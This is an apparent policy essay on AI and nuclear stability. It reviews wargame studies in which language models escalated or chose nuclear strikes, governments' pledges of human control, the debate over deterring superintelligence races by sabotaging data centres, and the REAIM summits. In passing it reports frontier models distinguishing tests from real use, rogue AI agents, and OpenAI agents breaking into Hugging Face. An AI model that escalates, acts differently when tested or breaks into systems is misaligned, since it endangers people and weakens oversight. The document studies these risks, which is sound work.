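*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, an early study by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), reports 150 simulations, ten for each of five models in each of three scenarios. In every simulation, copies of a single model played eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over the whole period. In a scenario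 with no initial conflict, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26.

In simulated wargames run by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 used them in at most about 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without the later training in safety and following instructions used them in about 7%, and one of its stated reasons was "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues presented the study as a proof of concept, and all five models are now old.

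In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against each other as leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from it. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. After one side took a step at the nuclear level, the other backed down only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

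All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to all-out war. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its contests with other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six of eight contests. An army that had tested the model only in open-ended crises would have misjudged the advice it would give in an urgent one.

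The rules of the game explain part of the escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more forceful action generally gained ground in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. The outcome counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. A side that made a concession therefore nearly always lost ground, whereas in a real crisis a concession might end the danger. Payne warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and he included no human players for comparison. He also expected newer models to supersede the ones he tested soon.

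Other experiments confirm how much the rules matter. In *Age of LLM* (2026), models competed in a strategy game that they could win by nuclear attack, conventional conquest or peace. All 18 matches under early versions of the rules ended in nuclear victory. The share fell to 78% after rule changes made conquest easier.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models each advise a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. R in the calculation above is then zero, so any chance of attack favours striking. In one version, the country was already certain to win without a nuclear launch. When asked in English, GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 runs of that version and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40% of them. When asked in Japanese, GPT-5.2 launched in 97% of runs and Claude in none.

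The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. When Touchent kept the question in English but told Claude which language to reason in, Claude launched in 93% of runs with English reasoning and 37% with Japanese. He presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refuse to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. The launch rates therefore cannot show what those models would recommend to a government. But a military that tests its software in one language and uses it in another could be relying on results that no longer apply.

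Jensen and colleagues tested eight American and Chinese models without a contest, asking them to choose among fixed options in 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country in charge and the wording, asked each question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

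That figure is far lower than Payne's 95%, but the two use different units. Payne's is a share of whole games, and an average game contained about 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games of that length would include it. The choice of unit could therefore account for much of the gap, and the scoring and the pressure of a running contest probably account for much of the rest.

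The answers Jensen and colleagues collected were also unstable. The answer was the same in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real doctrine, since some states openly threaten early nuclear use. The format left out options a real adviser would consider, such as consulting allies or asking for more information, and the study has no human answers for comparison. Some of the researchers work for Scale AI, which, as Rivera and colleagues note, has developed military decision systems for the US government.

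Simple instructions can also change the results. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the 2024 study with one small model. Adding fewer than 50 words telling it to consider de-escalation before each choice cut the average escalation score by 57% and reduced nuclear use to zero. Making its output less random cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature, but results from one small model are weak evidence for that. Different instructions might raise escalation, and the leader who reads the advice may never see the instructions behind it.

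None of these experiments tested a system that any state uses for nuclear decisions, and Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make them. But the results show that a model's advice can change with a deadline, a different language, an instruction or a second attempt, so a promise of human control is stronger if it covers the advice as well as the final order.

### What governments have promised

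The promises differ on this point. In 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France made theirs in a paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons and five recognised nuclear states have undertaken to pursue disarmament. The three promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" covers at least some of the analysis that reaches a leader, but the paper does not specify which analysis is critical or how much involvement is enough.

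When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments had never jointly said this before, and American officials had spent part of that year urging China and Russia to match the Western promise. The Lima wording is narrower than that promise because it covers only the decision itself. A leader who ordered a strike because they trusted a machine's false alarm would still have complied with it. The statement also included no procedure for verifying compliance.

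Pressure for a universal rule grew in 2025. In June the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision on nuclear use, as Bruun and colleagues report. At the General Assembly's disarmament committee that autumn, more delegations than ever raised the possible use of AI in nuclear command, according to *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Mozambique told the committee that "most of today's safeguards predate the age of algorithmic warfare".

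Mexico proposed a resolution, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The United Nations catalogue lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other original sponsors. All six sponsors belong to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Their text passed in December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, all nuclear-armed, voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The other nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against it.

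Four of the opponents had therefore promised human control themselves. France and the United Kingdom co-sponsored the broader resolution on military AI that the Assembly adopted the same day, so they were not hostile to UN work on the subject in general. The United States and Russia voted against both resolutions, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported from the committee stage.

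The official explanations were broad. The United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025) attributed the country's votes in the committee to its commitment to preventing nuclear war and the administration's wish for a more efficient UN. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) on the nuclear resolutions, also delivered for the United Kingdom and the United States, called the Non-Proliferation Treaty the foundation for reaching a world without nuclear weapons and favoured incremental progress. A government could hold all of these positions and still want people to decide on nuclear use.

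The resolution's text suggests more specific reasons. It demands human control and oversight of whole command, control and communications systems, whereas the Lima statement concerns one decision. Militaries may already automate many functions in these systems, such as routing messages or sorting sensor data, and a government might not want to defend each one to other states. The Assembly is also making demands about decisions that the three Western powers had called "sovereign" in their own promise.

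The UN General Assembly's adopted text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), also ties human control of nuclear weapons to disarmament. It opens by calling disarmament and the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. The nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted similar words at its 2010 review conference, so this sentence alone probably did not decide their votes. But the text came from six members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and the nuclear powers may have seen the sentence as part of a wider campaign.

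States that want to abolish nuclear weapons also worried that a rule about who may fire them implies that someone is allowed to fire them. Zimbabwe (2025) voted for the text but stated that its vote did not endorse any use or threat of use. On the same day, a resolution on the ban treaty passed by 119 to 45, with 12 abstentions. The AI text had almost the same support, but a fifth as many opponents and far more abstentions. Many governments that reject the ban treaty apparently did not want to vote against human control.

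The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, calls the resolution a cautious step toward reducing risk, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference could have helped bridge that divide. Its final documents need consensus, so any sentence on AI would have had the consent of all five recognised nuclear states. But the conference ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press reported. It was the third in a row to fail, and it left no agreed document that could include language on AI.

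### Why the promise is easy to make

Nuclear-armed governments readily promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons when they write the promise themselves. The promise covers one decision, whether to use the weapons, which leaders have always wanted to reserve for themselves and which military procedure already surrounds with codes and checks. No government says that it plans to hand this decision to a machine, so governments give up little by making the promise. Nobody has to admit inspectors, give up a sensor or limit a model, and diplomats can discuss the promise in the familiar terms of arms control.

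The promise still has some value. A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may be tempted to automate its retaliation. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more credible, because people have less power to hold back. A public promise gives officials an argument against such a system and gives rivals grounds to complain if they discover one. It can also serve as a model for broader understandings, such as the one on military decisions that Trump and Xi reportedly reached in Shenzhen in November 2026.

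But outsiders cannot check whether a state keeps the promise, because the evidence is in its most secret software and procedures. The promise also doesn't cover most of the dangers in the calculation above. A government may use AI to follow its rival's launchers, listen for its submarines and break into its command network without giving a machine any control over its own weapons. If R falls from 60 to 20 as a result, any decision to strike would still be made by a person, as the promise requires.

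The promise also does not limit the frontier models that might supply these abilities. Nuclear rivals could agree to stay out of one another's command networks, or to keep language models out of the analysis of warnings. Either agreement would do more for crisis stability than another statement that humans will make the final decision. But staying out of command networks would mean giving up intelligence that rivals want in both peacetime and war, and neither side could easily check whether the other was keeping to either agreement.

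## A proposal to deter the race to superintelligence by threat of sabotage

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival powers can deter one another from racing to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work) by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close. Unlike promises about nuclear weapons, their proposal would limit AI directly. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each of two nuclear powers could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.

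Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running Scale AI at the time. Their strategy also covers keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive with other countries, but the threat of sabotage has drawn most of the debate. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, one of MAIM's main critics, calls it probably the most widely discussed answer to the danger that the race will end in war.

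### How the threat would work

A government might fear a rival's superintelligence project for two reasons. If the project succeeds, the rival may invent new weapons faster than anyone can counter them, and perhaps find a way around nuclear deterrence. If the developers lose control of the system, everyone is in danger. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that assurances would do little to calm the fear of dominance. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

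Hendrycks and his co-authors connect both fears to what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. Suppose one country is six months ahead of a rival and AI capability, on some measure, doubles every six months. Its models are then twice as capable as the rival's. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same lead makes them 64 times as capable. A rival that could tolerate a six-month lead at today's pace might therefore be unwilling to accept it during a recursion.

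The threatened sabotage would escalate in steps. It starts with espionage, since a saboteur has to know what to attack. Agents might then secretly spoil a training run so that the finished model performs worse than its builders expected. An open cyberattack could cut off a data centre's power or cooling. The next step is physical attacks on data centres, and the last is threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. At each step the developer has a chance to stop before the sabotage escalates further.

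For the threat to work as a deterrent, each government must be able to see roughly what the other is building, and both must know which activities would provoke sabotage. The threatened government must also believe that the sabotage would succeed. Finally, it must be confident that its rival will not sabotage it if it avoids those activities, because otherwise it gains nothing by holding back.

Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want governments to discuss red lines, tie their threats to particular activities and accept some inspection. They also advise against fortifying AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. This advice is unusual, since governments normally protect what they value, but a threat of sabotage works only if the project is vulnerable to it.

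### When sabotage looks worthwhile

Suppose a government thinks there is a probability q that its rival's project will either succeed or run out of control, and that either outcome would cause it a loss D. Sabotage would cause it a loss C, including the harm from any retaliation. If sabotage always works, attacking looks better when q × D is greater than C. This calculation has the same form as the one for a nuclear first strike, with a data centre as the target.

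Suppose D is 100 and C is 5. A government then does better to attack if it puts q above 0.05. One that puts q at 0.02 expects to lose 2 by waiting, which is less than the 5 it would lose by attacking, so it leaves the project alone. One that puts q at 0.10 expects to lose 10 by waiting, so it attacks.

The estimate can cross that line even if the project itself does not change. Two advisers might agree that if the rival reaches superintelligence, the chance of disaster is one half. One thinks the rival has a 4% chance of getting there before the government next reviews the matter, which makes q 0.02. The other thinks the chance is 20%, which makes q 0.10. They disagree only about the timetable, yet the first would recommend waiting and the second would recommend an attack. Informed people disagree by more than this. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the forecasts of Kreps and Brundage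 are more than a decade apart.

The developer cannot know which adviser the rival's leader believes. If it assumes that q is 0.02 when the leader has settled on 0.10, it will keep working and be surprised by the attack. Disagreement over timelines is therefore dangerous even if the adviser who expects superintelligence soon is wrong.

Expectations about the future can also prompt an attack. Suppose the project poses no danger this year, but the government expects q to be 0.10 next year. If sabotage will still cost 5 by then, the government can wait. But if the rival is moving its computers into a mountain, sabotage might cost 15 next year, more than the expected loss of 10. The rival's attempt to protect itself then gives the government a reason to attack at once, at a cost of 5, rather than expect to lose 10 later.

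People disagree about D as well. If Fearon is right that AGI could not disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, D might be 30, and the threshold for q would rise from 5% to about 17%. Someone who fears human extinction might set D at 1,000, and then any q above 0.5% would justify an attack.

The assumption that sabotage always works is too optimistic. If an attack removes only 30% of the danger, it is worth 3 when q is 0.10, and the government should wait. C is even harder to estimate than q, because retaliation could range from a diplomatic protest to nuclear war.

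### Objections and replies

Several critics doubt that a government would know when to attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small advances, sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment would offer one country complete dominance. Even a brilliant scientific discovery takes time to test and manufacture. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare the problem to slicing a salami, because China would never have an obvious occasion to respond if the United States advanced a little at a time.

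*Refining MAIM* (2025) makes a similar objection. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, in a series whose authors speak only for themselves. The essay points out that a company can move closer to automated research without aiming at it, because a model that is better at programming will also be more useful for building AI.

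Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AI systems building its own successors is a usable red line. They write that, on most projections, such a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also deny that red lines have to be exact. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. But a cyberattack that took down the American power grid would be obvious to everyone, while a foreign government might not notice when a company's last human researcher stopped checking the AI systems' work.

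David Abecassis, another critic whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, worries that a recursion could take only days or weeks. The proposed red line therefore works best if the recursion is abrupt enough to recognise but slow enough to interrupt. METR's measurements so far show fast growth with no obvious break, which fits Mazarr's view that no clear trigger will appear but does little to support his expectation of a slow transition.

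Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that even a clear red line is useless if nobody can see when a rival crosses it. His guest commentary appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. The MIRI essay argues that the proposal is circular, because governments are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but cannot tell when to carry out the threat without inspections.

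Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they argue that it would do so in any race to superintelligence. Any such race would indeed create fear and suspicion, but a declared policy of sabotage adds pressure to attack. A government that has promised to attack if a rival crosses a certain line will look weak if it does nothing when it thinks the rival has crossed it.

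The critics also doubt that sabotage would work. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that developers can rebuild a destroyed data centre, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. The MIRI essay points out that developers who discover that someone has tampered with a model can go back to an earlier saved version. It also cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran but probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached.

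Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. They describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, and say that powerful states could cut off supplies of the best chips for months or years. But these claims describe the AI industry of 2025, and a developer that took the threat of sabotage seriously would try to become less vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* argues that once projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

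Unreliable sabotage is also a weak deterrent. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a developer, and a project costing 10 is certain to build it unless sabotaged. If the developer thinks sabotage has an 80% chance of stopping the project, it still expects a return of 20 on the 10 it spends. Giving up becomes the better choice only if that chance exceeds 90%.

The MIRI essay concludes that a credible threat would probably have to include punishment, such as attacks on targets outside the AI industry, which makes escalation more likely. Rehman and his co-authors add that a developer that halts in response to a threat loses its programme, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can help even if the developer never gives up. The developer would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous methods, and other governments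 would learn something about its intentions from its refusal to negotiate.

The threat could also lead to the war it is meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that nuclear war was a greater risk than American dominance, in which case the threat of sabotage would not be credible. If both governments did believe the threat, Mazarr and his colleagues fear that each would watch the other with near paranoia and might attack because it had misread the evidence. They call this situation a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

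Hendrycks and Khoja regard a bid for total dominance as aggression and sabotaging it as self-defence. They expect norms to change as security officials come to understand the stakes. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most people currently consider it legitimate to train an AI model and outrageous to fire missiles at a data centre. A government that agreed with Hendrycks and Khoja would still have to persuade the country it attacked that the strike was self-defence.

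Another objection concerns the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and it can usually see the missiles coming and tell who launched them. Under MAIM, a government threatens to attack a rival's unfinished project. Mazarr argues that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on both sides knowing that a first strike would fail.

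Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but do not think it counts against MAIM. They say MAIM is a form of pre-emption, which does not require weapons that survive a first strike or proof of who carried out the sabotage, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, whereas the United States and China have them. A government that pre-empts also has to rely on an estimate of q, while one that retaliates needs to know what has already happened.

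Wildeford and Delaney complain that the original paper does not make clear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. In a comment under their essay, someone writing as one of the paper's authors agrees that the paper could have been clearer. The commenter presents it as a fact that AI projects are now vulnerable to sabotage, and recommends that governments keep them that way.

There is little public evidence that governments will behave this way. In April 2025 the MIRI essay asked why no threats or sabotage were yet visible beyond controls on chip exports. Mazarr later judged that neither Washington nor Beijing was thinking in these terms. Some sabotage could be secret, but a threat can deter a government only if that government knows about it.

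### Protection, earlier limits and inspection

Some RAND researchers would rather make attacks on AI projects pointless. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also disperse and defend its data centres, gather better intelligence, keep up with Chinese progress and prepare society for attacks and accidents involving AI.

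*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise emphasizes resilience, together with ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The strategy is meant to help the country survive the transition whichever way it goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

In the calculation above, these plans raise C for an attacker and lower D for a country that fears being overtaken. But Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive and heavily fortified race would cause panic. A rival has little reason to attack an AI project that is already well protected, but more reason to attack while the protection is being built. Protection also does nothing about the fear of lost control, because China would feel no safer from a runaway American AI if the data centre that produced it were well protected.

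Mazarr thinks this second kind of danger will matter more. Well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, he wrote that AI might start causing serious but separate incidents within months, through misuse or loss of control. Rivals cannot remedy such incidents by attacking each other's data centres.

The MIRI essay proposes keeping deterrence but setting the threshold much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power in large data centres. A foreign government can watch a factory more easily than it can judge how much research a model is doing without help. The aim is to prevent advanced AI altogether, so countries would have to make the large sacrifice of giving up or postponing its benefits. Governments that want to lead in AI are unlikely to accept that without much stronger evidence of danger.

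Verification would let governments check what a rival is doing before deciding whether to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections of data centres and technology that confirms where AI chips are. These measures could support a threat of sabotage, but governments could also adopt them without one.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is secretly running a recursion that will end in disaster. With D at 100 and C at 5, the threshold for attacking is 5%, so the government is ready to attack. If it then sends inspectors who would find such a project 80% of the time, and they find nothing, its estimate falls to about 2% and waiting looks better. Inspection can be useful without being perfect, since even inspectors who would find only a little more than half of such projects could bring the estimate below 5%. But inspection would do less to reassure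 a government that feared extinction. If D is 1,000, the threshold drops to 0.5%, and an estimate of 2% is still about four times too high.

Inspectors can confirm that chips are where their owner says they are without knowing whether the chips are running a forbidden experiment. To find out, they might need to see commercial secrets, the difficulty that led Vaynman and Volpe to doubt traditional arms control for AI. A list of data centres would also help anyone planning to attack them, so a government may refuse to supply one while its rival threatens sabotage.

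Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will accept verification only under strong pressure, which deterrence would provide. Mazarr would start with restraint and then add other confidence-building measures. Neither approach has been tried between AI powers. But if a government is seriously considering an attack, inspections can show that it is unnecessary, which a threat alone cannot do.

### What players did in the exercises

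Games with officials and experts provide some evidence about how people might reason in such a crisis. RAND runs two-hour exercises called "Day After AGI", in which players act as the senior officials who advise an American president. Girven, of the RAND team, reports 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per run. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the total number of simulations is now in the hundreds.

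*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario that closely resembles the situation MAIM addresses. Players first learned from American intelligence that China's leaders had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announced that it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI, and asked the government for support.

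Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage acted more aggressively, even if this meant cutting short the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Others emphasised safety and were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

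These differences match the calculation well. The players received the same reports, but their advice varied with their beliefs about what AGI would do and how soon. They also wanted the government to be able to check technical claims quickly, which suggests that they knew how much depended on guesswork. But six two-hour discussions cannot show how often real officials would choose each course. The players also all played the American side, and China's actions were scripted.

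RAND has also looked at loss of control that doesn't involve a rival's bid for dominance. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario that begins with a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games of "Intelligence Rising", an exercise in which participants explore possible futures for AI, played over four years. The people who ran the games concluded that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. They also saw how hard it was to reconcile the interests of companies with those of countries.

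These are the impressions of the facilitators, some of whom helped design the game. A race may have been destabilising partly because of the game's rules. The games are useful for finding problems that strategists have overlooked, but governments cannot use them to estimate how likely a real race is to end badly.

The most direct evidence about sabotage, and also the weakest, comes from two series of tabletop games described in the MIRI essay. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly, and both projects slowed down. The essay reports no game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development, but acknowledges that the sample is small. If real governments behaved this way, they might settle into years of low-level sabotage, with neither the war that critics fear nor the restraint that Hendrycks and his co-authors want.

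Governments have started to take part in such exercises. *AI National Security Scenarios* reports on a full-day exercise that Canada's Privy Council Office and CIGI, a Canadian think tank, hosted in the spring of 2025. The participants came from government, universities and business, and the report describes its findings as preliminary. A game in which American and Chinese officials played their own sides would be more informative about MAIM, since the proposal depends on how the two governments interpret each other.

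### Where governments could discuss it

Few existing forums could take up MAIM. The mandate of the UN's military talks excludes civilian data centres, and that of its scientific panel excludes plans to attack them. The Security Council could discuss the subject, but governments are unlikely to reveal in a public debate which projects they would sabotage.

Direct talks between the United States and China are the most plausible place to clarify red lines. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, writing as one of the paper's authors, suggests that governments do this over time through official and unofficial talks. Unofficial meetings could come first, since they commit nobody. The AI incident reporting system that the two governments discussed in 2026 could also help by letting one of them explain that an alarming event was an accident.

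The two governments could start with Mazarr's proposed promise not to attack each other's AI projects, rather than with threats. The promise would be easier to discuss in public than a list of targets. Mazarr also suggests that the two countries could coordinate against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons.

But talks between two governments would not resolve the problem for other countries. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Russia would not take part in those talks, and neither would countries that host American or Chinese data centres and might become targets.

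## The summits on responsible military AI, 2023 to 2026

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are voluntary and the host sets the programme, so they never needed a mandate to discuss frontier AI. Governments have met three times, in The Hague in 2023, in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. At A Coruña, the opening panel was about frontier AI, and the final document mentioned it. Neither the United States nor China endorsed that document, and observers disagreed about whether AI was really progressing rapidly or whether that claim was marketing.

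### From The Hague to Seoul

The first summit grew out of a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament that called on the government to work on a treaty regulating the use of autonomous weapons, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). South Korea co-hosted the meeting, and about 2,000 delegates from governments, companies and research institutes attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). The hosts wanted the delegates to reach a common understanding of the opportunities and dangers of military AI, a much more modest goal than a treaty.

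The result was a non-binding "Call to Action". News reports cited more than 60 endorsements, but the Dutch government's official list has 57 names. The United States and China are both on the list, although China also recommended working through the UN, as the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* reported. According to TechSpot, Israel attended without endorsing the text, and the organisers had not invited Russia.

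The Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) listed unintended escalation among people's concerns about military AI but recommended no specific step to prevent it. Critics quoted in iTnews Asia's *Nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* complained about this at the time. The text, issued less than three months after ChatGPT's release, contains nothing on weapons of mass destruction, loss of control or general-purpose models. The endorsing states acknowledged that AI advances mainly in the civilian sector, but concluded only that companies should join the discussion. They also recognised that adopting AI late may put an army at a disadvantage and that adopting it before enough testing may cause accidental harm. Three years later, participants at the A Coruña summit were arguing about which of these dangers was greater.

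The Seoul summit of September 2024 drew representatives of more than 90 states, and 61 states supported its "Blueprint for Action", according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The supporters included the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan. China sent a delegation and joined the ministers' discussion but did not support the text, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024).

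Of the three documents, the Blueprint deals most fully with strategic stability. It warns of an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict (REAIM, 2024). The supporting states stressed the need to keep AI from helping governments or terrorists acquire weapons of mass destruction. They also repeated, almost word for word, the 2022 Western promise of human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

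That sentence may have been one reason China did not endorse the Blueprint. Two months later in Lima, Xi accepted narrower wording that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Blueprint's supporters did not mention loss of control or general-purpose AI.

### What A Coruña added and dropped

Spain had planned to host the third summit in the second half of 2025 but held it on 4 and 5 February 2026, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary by Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu of RSIS, a research school in Singapore. The summit's aim was to put the principles of the first two summits into practice.

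In the programme it issued three days before the summit, REAIM (2026) scheduled a 50-minute panel called "The Frontier Challenge: Artificial General Intelligence (AGI), Agentics, and Human Control" as the first discussion. Only four of the 24 smaller sessions planned for the first day had AI agents or nuclear weapons in their titles. The others were on topics such as weapons, cyber operations, staff training, maintenance and logistics.

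The day before the summit, HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, held a workshop on a chart that records who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed at each stage of a military system's life (HCSS, 2026). Such a chart works well when an army orders a system for a known task. If the army instead buys access to a general model that a company has already trained for civilian customers, it had no part in the early stages and may know little about them.

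The final document, "Pathways to Action", is the first in the series to mention loss of control and AGI, but it omits several of the strategic subjects from Seoul.

| Subject | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Unintended escalation, in a list of concerns | Escalation, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict | Escalation and miscalculation, with a suggestion of crisis communication |
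| Arms race | Absent | Listed as a risk | Absent |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Absent | AI must not contribute to their spread | Absent |
| Nuclear use | Absent | Human control of actions that inform and execute decisions | Absent |
| Loss of control | Absent | Absent | Listed as a risk, without a definition |
| General-purpose AI | Absent | Absent | AGI and superintelligence, as advances that may outpace assurance |

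"Loss of control" is undefined, so it could mean a model that resists its operators or a drone that has lost its radio link. The reference to AGI is clearer. REAIM put it in a paragraph on assurance, which means establishing that a system is reliable and secure, and urged governments to anticipate advances that might outpace the available assurance methods. This is a problem with frontier models, some of which can already distinguish a test from real use. But REAIM recommended no particular preparation for it and did not address how a large lead in AGI might affect relations between rivals.

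Most of the document concerns the routine buying and use of military software. It recommends that governments train operators, carry out legal reviews, keep records, write testing requirements into their procurement rules and limit each system to the uses it has been tested for. That limit is easy to apply to a program that recognises tanks. An army could also apply it to a frontier model by approving the model only for translation, but this would not affect what the developer's other customers did with the model or what the developer built next.

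The document's most valuable suggestion for strategic stability is that states consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis, to reduce the risk of unintended escalation. Such arrangements are mainly useful between armed rivals, but the nuclear-armed rivals did not endorse the document together. Pakistan endorsed it without India, and France and the United Kingdom endorsed it without Russia.

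### Who endorsed it

Published totals differ because the declaration stayed open for signature after the summit. When the summit closed on 5 February, 35 of the 85 states attending had signed, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Later counts gave 39 and then 40, and the latest list, in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45 names. Australia, Japan and Kenya are among the eleven additions. Costa Rica, one of the original 35 in ABC Color's *Más de 30 Estados firman un manifiesto para que la IA en* (2026), is no longer on the list.

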